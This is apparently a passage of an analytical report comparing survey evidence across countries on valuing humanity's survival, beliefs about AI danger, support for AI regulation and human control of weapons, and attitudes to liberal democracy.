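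In another study, about half of the 568 American participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. Most of them could then do the calculations, but their priorities did not change. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants, so their estimates more often fell short of their own requirement. The researchers suggest that people's priorities are fairly fixed and do not depend on the probabilities they state.

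"Fixed" may be too strong a word for people's priorities. The untrained groups in the two experiments answered nearly the same question about dividing resources, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March. The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it came about, which may have made extinction seem more pressing. People's priorities could well change with what they have just imagined, even if an argument doesn't change them.

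### Seven countries, twelve principles

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It surveyed 3,619 people between November 2024 and January 2025, about 500 each in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Participants rated twelve principles about duties to future people on a scale scored from 0 to 6. Most of the principles came from Western political philosophy, but the researchers added two from moral psychology, one about purity and one about authority, to avoid a purely Western list.

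The principle called "Survival of the World" requires people living today to ensure that humanity and civilisation "do not cease to exist because of our actions". It ranked third overall, with an average score of 5.06, behind keeping nature and society clean for future people (5.21) and avoiding harm to them (5.10). The principle that future people should be as well off as people today ranked last, at 4.71, but that score doesn't measure views on equality among people alive now.

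The seven national averages were also closest together for the survival principle (the variance between countries was 0.049, compared with 0.077 to 0.151 for the others). Hiromitsu and colleagues therefore place it in a core of principles that hold across cultures. This is good evidence that people everywhere endorse survival, but respondents in some countries rated nearly every principle highly. Subtracting each country's average rating (centring) shows how survival ranks against the other principles.

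| Country | Survival | Average of all twelve | Difference | Place among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.77 | +0.14 | 2nd |
| France | 5.01 | 4.79 | +0.22 | 2nd |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.35 | +0.25 | 3rd |
| China | 5.21 | 4.99 | +0.22 | 3rd |
| India | 5.13 | 5.19 | −0.06 | 9th |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.25 | 5.28 | −0.03 | 7th |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.24 | +0.03 | 6th |

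Indians rated survival higher than Americans did (5.13 against 4.91), but the order reverses after centring (−0.06 against +0.14). Japan moves from the lowest score to the highest. Survival also goes from being the least variable principle to one of the four most variable, with a variance of about 0.014 in the centred scores. The raw averages were close together because the publics that gave high ratings in general rated survival lower than other principles, and these two tendencies cancelled out.

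Half of the Indian respondents gave human survival the top mark, so the results don't show that Indians care little about it. Those respondents could not have rated survival above the other principles they cared about most, because the scale went no higher. With about 500 people per country, each average probably also has a margin of error of around a tenth of a point, which is large relative to a difference of 0.2. The choice of method hardly matters for the United States and China, because both publics rated survival highly and placed it near the top of the list.

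The evidence for the researchers' broader theory is weaker. They expected people in richer countries to favour principles that protect individuals, and people elsewhere to favour principles that hold groups together. The results didn't fit, so they proposed a division between "Survival Justice", which concerns preventing irreversible harm, and "Distributive Justice", which concerns sharing benefits and burdens between generations. But factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, found no stable groups of principles in the combined data from all seven countries. The main pattern was that people who liked one principle tended to like them all. The proposed division is therefore based largely on a map of how similar the seven countries' answers were, and a map with only seven points can be interpreted in many ways.

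The samples were also skewed. In China, 92% of respondents lived in cities, 85% had a degree, and only two of 498 were 65 or older. In the United States, 36% lived in cities and 33% had a degree. The researchers adjusted for age, education and residence when they compared countries, but this corrects only part of the skew. Within the Chinese sample, older people rated the survival-related principles higher, so including more of them might have raised the score. In the American sample, conservatives and others did not differ detectably in their support for these principles, which makes it less likely that support for the value itself will change with an election.

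The survival principle forbids *causing* extinction, so a person could accept it without thinking that extinction by asteroid would be especially bad. This is not a serious drawback for a treaty on AI, since an AI that destroyed humanity would be something people had built.

### Reasons to keep humanity going

We can't learn much from surveys about why people value human continuity, and the reasons differ between traditions. One Confucian reason is duty to family. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, taught that having no descendants was the worst way to fail one's parents. *What Is the Meaning of Reproduction for Individuals* (2025) finds a wider reason in the idea of *shengsheng*, the constant generation of life. The *Book of Changes*, a Confucian classic, describes giving life as the great virtue of Heaven and Earth. Kong Yingda, a scholar who died in 648, argued that this virtue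 is great only because Heaven and Earth give life constantly. Dong Zhongshu had earlier called this activity benevolence and held that humans receive their own benevolence from Heaven. Someone who accepts these ideas has a reason to think extinction much worse than near-extinction, because only extinction would end the generation of human life.

Not all Chinese thought supports this view. The Daoist classic attributed to Laozi says that Heaven and Earth are not benevolent and treat all things as "straw dogs", which suggests that nature has no preference for human beings. Confucian reasons have also lost some influence in China. *What Is the Meaning of Reproduction for Individuals* describes how intellectuals attacked filial piety in the early twentieth century, how young people then moved away from their parents to the cities, and how many of those born since the 1990s put personal freedom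 ahead of family duty. A Chinese official may therefore want humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to Confucianism.

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to give three Christian reasons why it would be gravely wrong for humanity to destroy itself. First, Aquinas thought that God's plan shows in people's natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and extinction would be a complete and permanent failure of that duty. Second, humanity would be guilty of pride, since it would have overestimated its control over its own technology and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Third, human beings have a special dignity because they are the only bodily creatures that can know the truth about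 God.

Like the survival principle in the seven-country survey, Riedener's argument covers extinction that people bring about themselves, not natural disasters. He argues that many Christians could accept these reasons without accepting Aquinas's views on contraception or suicide. Still, Christians have not always agreed that humanity ought to reproduce. Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

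Secular writers often point out how much of present life depends on there being people later. A 2020 essay in the New Statesman observes that medical researchers and political activists work towards goals that may be reached only after their deaths. Philosophers, writers and athletes take part in long-standing practices that gain some of their meaning from being handed on. Lit Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* notes that parents teach their children values partly because they want those values to last. If humanity died out, much of what people do now would lose its point, even if nobody suffered.

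Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, reach the same conclusion by counting future lives. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, which makes 10¹⁷ future lives. Raising the chance of this future by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth as much as saving a billion people for certain (10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹). This reasoning puts preventing extinction above almost everything else. The Confucian and secular appeals to continuity treat extinction as a special kind of loss, but they don't make every other duty negligible by comparison.

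These reasons also imply different views of what has to survive. A small group that kept no books or rituals would preserve the species, but not the practices described as valuable in the *New Statesman* essay. Machines that preserved human knowledge might satisfy someone who cares about learning but appal someone who cares about ancestors and descendants. Philosophers have only begun to discuss such cases. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* asks whether it would matter if a new human species replaced ours, or if everyone had freely chosen extinction. For now, states can set these disagreements aside and agree to prevent disasters that nobody has chosen.

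### Views that resist it

Some people reject the idea that humanity ought to continue. *Antinatalists* believe it is wrong to bring people into existence. Their best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, having a child always harms the child, and never provides a benefit that anyone would otherwise have been deprived of. Benatar would like people to stop having children until humanity dies out, but he doesn't want anyone to be killed. Antinatalists can therefore support rules against dangerous AI for the sake of people already alive.

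On the more moderate *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so extinction would be bad because of the deaths and suffering it involves, and only slightly worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everybody. This fits the answer most of Schubert and colleagues' participants gave to the plain version. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on an effective altruist forum, mentions this view as a reason to spend less on preventing extinction, but its writer is more troubled by the possibility that humanity ought to die out.

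Religious beliefs about the end times can weaken the case for preventing extinction, even among people who think extinction would be bad. Some believers may think precautions are unnecessary because God will not let humanity destroy itself, an objection Riedener considers and rejects. Others may expect God to end the present world at a time nobody can change. Coleman and colleagues note that many religious stories about the apocalypse describe a temporary upheaval, not the permanent end of humankind. In these cases, believers disagree with other people about what will happen but may value human life just as much.

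The surveys suggest that few people welcome extinction. Between 7% and 9% of Coleman and colleagues' American and Chinese participants called it good, and another 21–27% called it neither good nor bad. Those who chose "neither" may hold a person-affecting view or may have been unsure. In May 2025, the Oregon Research Institute began *The End of the World*, a project to study public attitudes with nationally representative surveys. These should give a better idea of how common indifference is.

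### Would people give anything up?

A sceptic could discount this endorsement because survey respondents give up nothing by favouring human survival, and a good deal of evidence supports that view. In Coleman and colleagues' first American study, 63% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority". Yet 71% of the same participants said the risk would have to be higher than they believed it was to deserve top priority. At least 34% must have given both answers, which contradict each other. The median participant also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. That would be more than $10 trillion a year, but participants were not asked which taxes should rise to pay for it.

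Support for avoiding extinction fell when people had to weigh it against other goals. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than they would have if people had ranked at random (a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with 2.29), so many people must have put it at or near the top, and many others at or near the bottom. Coleman and colleagues did not give their Chinese participants this task.

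Hiromitsu and colleagues tested something closer to a real policy. They asked people to imagine that their government wanted to ban an advanced technology, such as AI or nuclear technology, that would bring benefits now but harm future people. Participants marked every principle they would find persuasive as an argument for the ban. In China, 37% marked the survival principle and 7% found no argument persuasive, compared with 26% and 17% in the United States. Across the seven countries, people who found none persuasive had still given survival an average rating of 4.66 out of 6. The researchers conclude that these people object to the policy rather than the principle. That seems likely, although only 17 of these 405 people mentioned a ban when they explained their answers.

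Respondents did not say whether they would vote for the ban, and they were asked to imagine that their country was the only one in the world. Because they had no rival countries to consider, their answers are better evidence about a ban that every country observed than about one that a single country adopted alone.

Survey answers can show what people prefer, even if they don't show how strongly. A high rating alone is little evidence that people would make sacrifices for human survival. But respondents could have endorsed the other eleven principles just as easily, and Americans and Chinese people still rated survival above most of them. They could also have easily called extinction bad, but about three in ten did not.

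An agreement between states doesn't require their publics to put human survival first. Someone who would make preventing extinction the top priority only if the risk reached 30% could consistently want her government to spend money on safety tests when she thinks the risk is 5%. It would be much harder to persuade her to support a long halt to AI development that made her country poorer.

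## Beliefs about AI danger and support for safety rules

Wanting humanity to survive gives people a reason to restrict AI only if they think AI could endanger it. Similar shares of Americans and Chinese people call extinction bad, but Chinese people view AI much more favorably. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. The gap in the KPMG survey that Wang cites was nearly as wide.

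### Hope and fear in nine countries

These questions ask people to weigh benefits against risks, so the answers don't show what they think of each. A person who expects AI to end poverty could consider it very dangerous and still say that the benefits are greater. *Beyond Killer Robots*, the nine-country survey on military AI, asked about benefits and risks separately. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each country between January and March 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Four statements were about benefits, such as economic growth, and four were about risks, such as unemployment. One of the risk statements was that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity".

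| Country | Benefits (average) | Risks (average) | Benefits minus risks | Existential threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | +0.68 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | −0.12 | 5.33 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | −0.54 | 4.85 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | −0.59 | 5.40 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 | −0.66 | 5.03 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | −0.75 | 5.59 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | −0.96 | 5.54 |
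| Britain | 4.37 | 5.39 | −1.02 | 5.60 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.43 | −1.18 | 5.65 |

China is the only one of the nine where people agreed more with the benefits than with the risks. Chinese respondents gave the highest score for benefits and the lowest for risks, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain the result, because it would raise both scores. Two of the eight statements concern parties and voters, which mean something different in a one-party state. Leaving out those two statements makes the contrast between China and the United States slightly larger.

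On the existential threat itself, China stands out less. The Chinese average is above the midpoint and about the same as the Italian one. In both China and the United States, people agreed with this statement more than with the other three risks, which were unemployment, manipulation of voters and loss of control over their lives. The statement is an easy one to accept, though. Somebody who thinks AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity can strongly agree that it "could", and somebody who expects her government to keep AI in check can agree that unchecked AI would be dangerous without being worried. (The German version said "will" instead of "could", which may have lowered the German score.)

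Chinese respondents agreed more strongly that AI would help humanity deal with existential threats (5.14) than that it could pose one (4.89). Americans agreed more strongly that AI could pose such a threat (5.59) than that it would help deal with them (4.44). Two people who both put human survival first could therefore want opposite policies, because one sees AI mainly as protection and the other mainly as a danger.

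### Chinese students in 2024

China Brief's *Survey* (2024) is an earlier and more detailed study of opinion among people likely to become influential in China. It polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. Only 17% saw AI as a possible threat to humanity, while 64% did not, and four-fifths expected AI to do more good than harm. Yet 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

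The students were less supportive of a pause, with 35% in favour of a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 43% against. A separate Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research institute, found a similar pattern. About 27% of its respondents supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models, but 91% supported a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause, depending on the pollster and the wording. The countries differed much more over a pause than over rules, although the American polls came soon after a widely publicised open letter calling for a pause, which may have raised support.

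The students' answers about extinction also depended on what they were comparing. They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put it last in a similar ranking. But existential risk was the students' second most common first choice for the most worrying risk of AI, after surveillance and loss of privacy. They apparently thought AI was unlikely to end humanity, but considered that possibility one of its more serious risks.

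These students are not typical of China, and they may not have spoken freely, since they gave the researchers their account details on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, to receive payment. China Brief notes that the questions about regulation and cooperation with America were the politically sensitive ones, and that the students' answers to both matched official policy. Caution is less likely to explain the low figure for AI as a threat, since that question was fairly apolitical.

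We can't measure how opinion has changed since then by comparing the students' 17% with the 4.89 in the 2026 survey, because the people and the questions were different. The newer figure does show that Chinese internet users in general don't dismiss the danger. The students answered before the two countries held their first official talks on AI safety in May 2024. Two years later, as Wang notes, the governments agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", so the cooperation that most of the students thought necessary has at least begun.

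### Safety, innovation and who makes the rules

Polls in which large majorities support regulation show little about people's priorities. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment that made people choose between options. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

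Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that setting. Each proposal had three randomly chosen features:

- Its aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation in AI.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
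- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. They picked proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. If all of the difference comes from the other 57%, respondents chose safety about 60% of the time when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

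| Country | Agree that AI needs regulation (1–7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, not significant | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
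| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

The Chinese result is weak evidence that Chinese people prefer safety, and it is not evidence that they prefer innovation. If they had no preference, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in about 7% of surveys (p = 0.072), and researchers conventionally call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%. The result becomes significant when the researchers drop the weights that correct for age, gender and education. In the article, the Indian preference for safety is described as real but modest, but the supplement shows that it is just short of significant with the weights and significant without them.

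China's first place in support for regulation is less certain. Chinese respondents also rated all the proposals more highly than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how Chinese respondents use rating scales. Since China's lead over the United States is only 0.19 points, the two publics may well want regulation equally. The forced choices don't depend on rating scales, and in them Chinese respondents had a firmer preference about who should regulate than about what the rules should be for. They preferred governments over firms more strongly than respondents in any of the other six countries.

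China and the United States matter most for an agreement, and theirs were the only two publics that did not prefer international rules. The difference was clearest in warfare, where most of the other publics especially favored international rules, while Chinese respondents strongly preferred national ones and Americans again had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading AI powers are reluctant to share control of a technology in which their country is ahead. That is plausible, but the choice between national and international rules was also ambiguous. A treaty in which China and the United States each promise to test their own models would be an international agreement that works through national rules. A Chinese respondent who took "international rules" to mean a world regulator could reject them and still welcome such a treaty. The students who thought safety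 required cooperation with the United States may have had this kind of arrangement in mind.

Respondents who saw AI as a risk, thought its effects unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally chose safety more often than those who did not. Political leaning made little difference. This fits the idea that much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from differing beliefs about the facts. But the causation could run the other way, since cautious people may notice more risks.

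Richer and better-educated people cared less about safety. The researchers compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, while its preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. Officials and executives mostly belong to the first group, so they may be less inclined to prioritize safety than the people they govern or sell to. Government policy can be even further from public opinion. According to Lundgren and Tallberg, American policy at the time came closest to the least popular of the eight combinations, in which firms make national rules to promote innovation.

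The experiment is better evidence of attitudes toward ordinary caution than of attitudes toward extinction. Respondents could take "safety against AI harms" at work to mean protection from injury, surveillance or dismissal, and they didn't have to accept higher prices or slower growth to get it. Someone who chose the safety proposal in all nine pairs might still oppose a halt to AI development.

### Human control over weapons

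Asking about weapons is a useful way to test whether people want humans to stay in control, because people can easily imagine the consequences of letting a machine decide. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, again from 1 to 7.

| Use of AI by the military | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | 5.22 | 5.50 |
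| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The fully autonomous weapon was the least acceptable use in all nine countries. Chinese respondents rated every use more favourably than Americans did, but the average score fell in both countries when the AI carried out attacks alone instead of suggesting them, by 0.52 points in the United States and 0.42 in China. A general tendency to choose high numbers would affect both uses about equally, so the similar fall is better evidence of a shared preference for human control than the averages are.

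This preference is weaker than people's stated principles suggest. When respondents were asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, opposition averaged 6.05 out of 7 in the United States and 5.49 in China. Yet in eight of the nine countries, all except Britain, the average rating of the autonomous weapon was on the acceptable side of the midpoint. The description may explain some of this, because it referred to a defence system that destroys enemy "units", which could mean drones or missiles as easily as soldiers. Some people probably also hold the principle sincerely but give it up when they picture their own country under attack.

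The averages leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5% answered "cannot assess" to all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to answer this way, so the averages probably understate unease, and more so in France than in China.

People who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to military AI, and this expectation mattered more than whether they approved of using force in general. Moral objections to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to people's views of the six uses taken together, but they clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. A treaty that requires human control over lethal force would therefore have more public support than one against military AI as a whole.

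Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI when their other attitudes were held constant. The researchers suggest that some respondents think their own army needs AI because it is dangerous. Others may simply consider AI important, and so rate both its risks and its military usefulness highly. The survey can't show which explanation is right. If the first is correct, convincing people that AI is dangerous could increase support for an arms race, unless they also believe that rivals will hold back.

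### Why Chinese respondents are more optimistic

Chinese optimism about AI predates ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. In an Ipsos poll published in January 2022, which China Brief cites, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Reactions to chatbots therefore cannot have created the gap.

Many Chinese people have seen new technology arrive alongside rising incomes. An essay in Asterisk describes how the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, and how the country went from having no high-speed railways in 2003 to 50,000 kilometres in 2025. But the same reforms that made the south rich put more than 24 million people in state industry out of work by the end of 1999, many of them in the north-east. The essay argues that people concluded that change cannot be stopped and that those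 who adapt too late lose everything, which the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, apparently afraid of becoming unemployable.

If this is right, a Chinese respondent who says that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean that missing out on it would be too risky. The essay cites figures in which 95% of respondents are willing to accept AI, although 49% expect it to replace jobs. The nine-country survey counts against the stronger version of this argument. Hidden fear of unemployment should show up when people are asked about unemployment directly, but Chinese respondents agreed less than Americans that AI would destroy jobs (4.67 against 5.23). Comparing the north-east with the Pearl River Delta would be a better test. If good experiences of growth make people optimistic, people in the Delta should be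 more hopeful.

The seven-country experiment gives some support to the explanation based on economic growth. Preferences for safety were weakest in China and India. Brazil and South Africa are also middle-income countries, but their economies have grown much more slowly in recent decades, and their publics preferred safety more clearly. However, China and India are also the only two countries in the experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg class as autocracies (China as closed, India as electoral), so the political system would explain the pattern equally well.

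Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared average attitudes to AI in all 47 countries in the KPMG data with each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. The KPMG data came from 48,340 adults questioned between November 2024 and January 2025. People in less democratic countries accepted AI more, trusted it more and thought it more trustworthy. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that citizens used to unexplained decisions by officials may also ask for fewer explanations from machines.

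Other differences between the countries account for much of this relationship. Without any controls, each extra point of democracy went with 0.133 points less acceptance of AI. The figure fell to 0.034 after controlling for knowledge of AI, self-rated skill in using it, and training. It was 0.046 with age, education, income and the share of women added, so five extra points of democracy went with about a quarter of a point less acceptance. With all these controls, democracy was still significantly related to acceptance and trustworthiness, but no longer to trust in AI. These two remaining relationships also held without China and three Arab autocracies, and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

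This working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, shows that regime type and attitudes are correlated, but it can't show that one causes the other. Its fullest model uses eleven variables to explain only 47 national averages, so some of its results could easily be due to chance. The model includes income per head but not how fast income has grown, so it doesn't test whether growth explains the pattern. Correcting for skill and training is also awkward, because people who like AI are more likely to learn to use it.

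Comparing Taiwan with China helps separate the explanations, because the two share a language and much of their culture, but Taiwan has competitive elections and a free press. In the nine-country survey, Taiwanese respondents were nearly as hopeful about AI as Chinese ones (5.00 against 5.24 for benefits) and much more hopeful than Americans (4.55). But they were nearly as worried as Americans (5.12 against 5.30 for risks), while Chinese respondents were much less worried (4.56). This suggests that rapid growth, or something else the two societies have in common, may raise hopes for AI, while something particular to the mainland keeps expressed fears low. However, this is weak evidence because Taiwan is only one case, and its people have another reason to like AI, since Taiwan makes the chips that AI runs on.

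Censorship could well be keeping those fears low. According to Wang, the authorities have removed articles that warned that AI would make creative work worse or argued for access to foreign AI tools, but they allow more discussion of job losses and fraud. If censorship were the main cause, Chinese and Taiwanese respondents should agree about jobs and differ mostly on politically sensitive risks. They do differ most about losing control of one's life as AI makes more decisions (0.91 points), but they also differ considerably about jobs (0.62). And the Peking and Tsinghua students named surveillance as their greatest worry about AI, even though the researchers had their WeChat accounts. Censorship probably explains part of why the fears are low, but not all of it.

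The effect of favourable media coverage in China is hard to separate from the effect of censorship, because the state both promotes AI and removes criticism of it. Favourable coverage doesn't always persuade people. In January 2026, state media remade a popular 1999 song about Windows 98 into one about robots, and Asterisk reports that the public largely ignored it. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would have to compare similar Chinese people who follow different news, including those who read foreign sites.

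Trust in government may work differently, by making people think that somebody will deal with the dangers. China Brief notes that people who are optimistic about AI usually want less regulation, but the Chinese students were optimistic and wanted a lot of it. They may have been optimistic because they expected the state to regulate AI. In the nine-country survey, Chinese respondents rated how responsibly their country acts in the world at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans rated theirs at 4.64. Some of that difference is probably due to respondents hiding their real views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not affect whether people wanted AI regulated, but that people who trusted government more had a stronger preference for governments, rather than firms, to write the rules. Both results are compatible with the idea that trust makes people less afraid of AI, but neither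 shows this directly.

How long the gap lasts will depend on what explains it. Optimism that depends on growth could fade if AI led to layoffs on the scale of the 1990s. Optimism that depends on trust in the state could survive layoffs, but not an accident that people knew the authorities had failed to prevent. The seven-country experiment and the nine-country survey both finished before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither shows how people in China or the United States reacted to it. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where support for regulation has changed sharply in response to prominent events.

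## Liberal democracy

Governments that agree humanity should survive can still disagree about who should rule. Liberal democracy is one answer, and nearly every government claims to have adopted at least part of it. Brunkert notes in *Overselling democracy claiming legitimacy* (2022) that more than 90% of the world's constitutions contain a claim to democratic rule.

Almost everyone approves of the word "democracy", so researchers learn more by asking separately about its parts: competitive elections, civil liberties, independent courts and limits on rulers. In much of the world, people think first of government that serves the people, which isn't part of liberal democracy as defined here because a king could also serve his people well. A country can do well on one of these and badly on the others. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that rates political systems, scores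 China at zero for representation because it holds no national elections. International IDEA's *China* places the country in the bottom quarter of the world for civil liberties and judicial independence, but in the top quarter for basic welfare.

### Support for the word and for its parts

In March and April 2026, the polling company Nira Data interviewed more than 94,000 people in 98 countries. More than two-thirds said it was very important for their country to have democracy, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026). Respondents also chose democracy's main purpose from four options, and the most common answer was improving living standards in 62% of the countries, freely choosing the government in 10%, and protecting individual rights in 9%. The previous edition, Nira Data's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025), lists the most common answer in each country.

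| Most common answer in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting individual rights and freedoms | United States, India, Germany, France, Taiwan |
| Freely choosing the government | Britain, New Zealand, Mexico |
| Improving living standards and well-being | China, Russia, Japan, Australia, Spain |
| Promoting a fair and peaceful society | Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Ukraine |

European countries appear in all four rows. China's most common answer, that democracy exists to raise living standards, is also the most common in Japan and Australia, so it is weak evidence of an authoritarian culture. In some countries it may have led by only a small margin, and people who chose it may well think elections are the way to raise living standards.

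The World Values Survey, an academic project that has compared countries since 1981, surveyed 3,036 people in China in 2018. Its *Importance of democracy (Q250)* (2023) shows that 83% rated the importance of democracy at 8 or more out of 10. When asked whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy, 64% gave a score of 8 or more (World Values Survey, *Democracy*, 2023), so at least 47% did both. Having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" was a good system to 39% and a bad one to 59% (World Values Survey, *Political system*, 2023). These percentages come from raw counts that are not weighted to match the population.

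Support in China for a strong leader who ignores parliament is not unusual. Worldwide, more than two-fifths of respondents in the survey's latest round favoured a strong leader and nearly a quarter favoured army rule, although only about a tenth called democracy bad, according to Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*. Another Democracy Digest article puts support for a strong leader at 52%, up from 38% in 2009. The Chinese answers are hard to interpret. List experiments have shown that many Chinese people overstate their support for the government, but it isn't obvious which answer to this question is politically safe. The state praises its parliament, the National People's Congress, so a respondent could reject a leader who ignores parliament without criticising anybody in power.

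Democracies are also divided internally. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) found that support for a strong leader had risen in eight of the countries it surveyed. About seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy works (Pew Research Center, 2026), though this finding doesn't show whether they want more democracy or less. According to a summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. An American negotiator who defended liberal democracy abroad would face awkward questions about its condition in the United States.

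Indians most often name individual rights as democracy's purpose. In 2025 they rated their own political system 3.12 out of 5 on Nira Data's eight questions about elections, courts, speech and similar matters. Chinese respondents rated theirs 3.1, although China, unlike India, doesn't hold national elections. Nira's researchers caution that favourable answers may reflect state-controlled information. Europeans doubt their courts, and on average rated the likelihood that courts would stop a government that broke the law at 2.63 out of 5. Romanians, who also put individual rights first in 2025, were especially sceptical a year later, as Iorgoveanu reports in *We are second to last in Europe, in the democracy index* (2026). These ratings are poor evidence of what people want, because people can value a protection highly and think they don't have it.

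### What people take the word to mean

Support for democracy reaches 70% or more in most autocracies. To explain this, *Democracy Misunderstood* (Welzel and Kirsch, 2017) examines what people mean by the word. It uses World Values Survey interviews with about 75,000 people in 60 countries between 2010 and 2014. Respondents rated how essential various items were to democracy, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (definitely). Three of the items express liberal ideas of democracy and three what Welzel and Kirsch call authoritarian ones.

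| Statement | Strong agreement (8–10) | Outright rejection (1) |
|---|---|---|
| People choose their leaders in free elections | 67% | 3% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 65% | 4% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 56% | 4% |
| People obey their rulers | 37% | 12% |
| The army takes over when government is incompetent | 21% | 28% |
| Religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws | 18% | 28% |

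In 2018, 64% of Chinese respondents rated free elections highly, close to the 67% in this table. Countries differ much more on the authoritarian statements. On a 0-to-1 index averaging the three, Germany and Sweden scored 0.16, while Egypt and Pakistan scored about 0.85. More than a fifth of all respondents scored above 0.6 on both the liberal and the authoritarian statements. In Japan, people who agreed with one set tended to reject the other (a correlation of −0.41), but in India they tended to agree with both (+0.45). People in countries with high authoritarian scores also overestimated how democratic their own country was, which could explain why so many people support democracy without opposing an autocratic government.

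Some of this agreement may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements, which could also produce India's positive correlation. The statement about obeying rulers is also ambiguous. In the survey's next round, Nordic respondents rated it surprisingly high, although they also scored highest in the world on the liberal statements. Puranen and Brunkert (2026), in *Nordic Political Culture*, attribute this to trust in institutions, because a Swede may think of obeying laws made by people she helped elect. An Egyptian who gives the same rating could mean something different.

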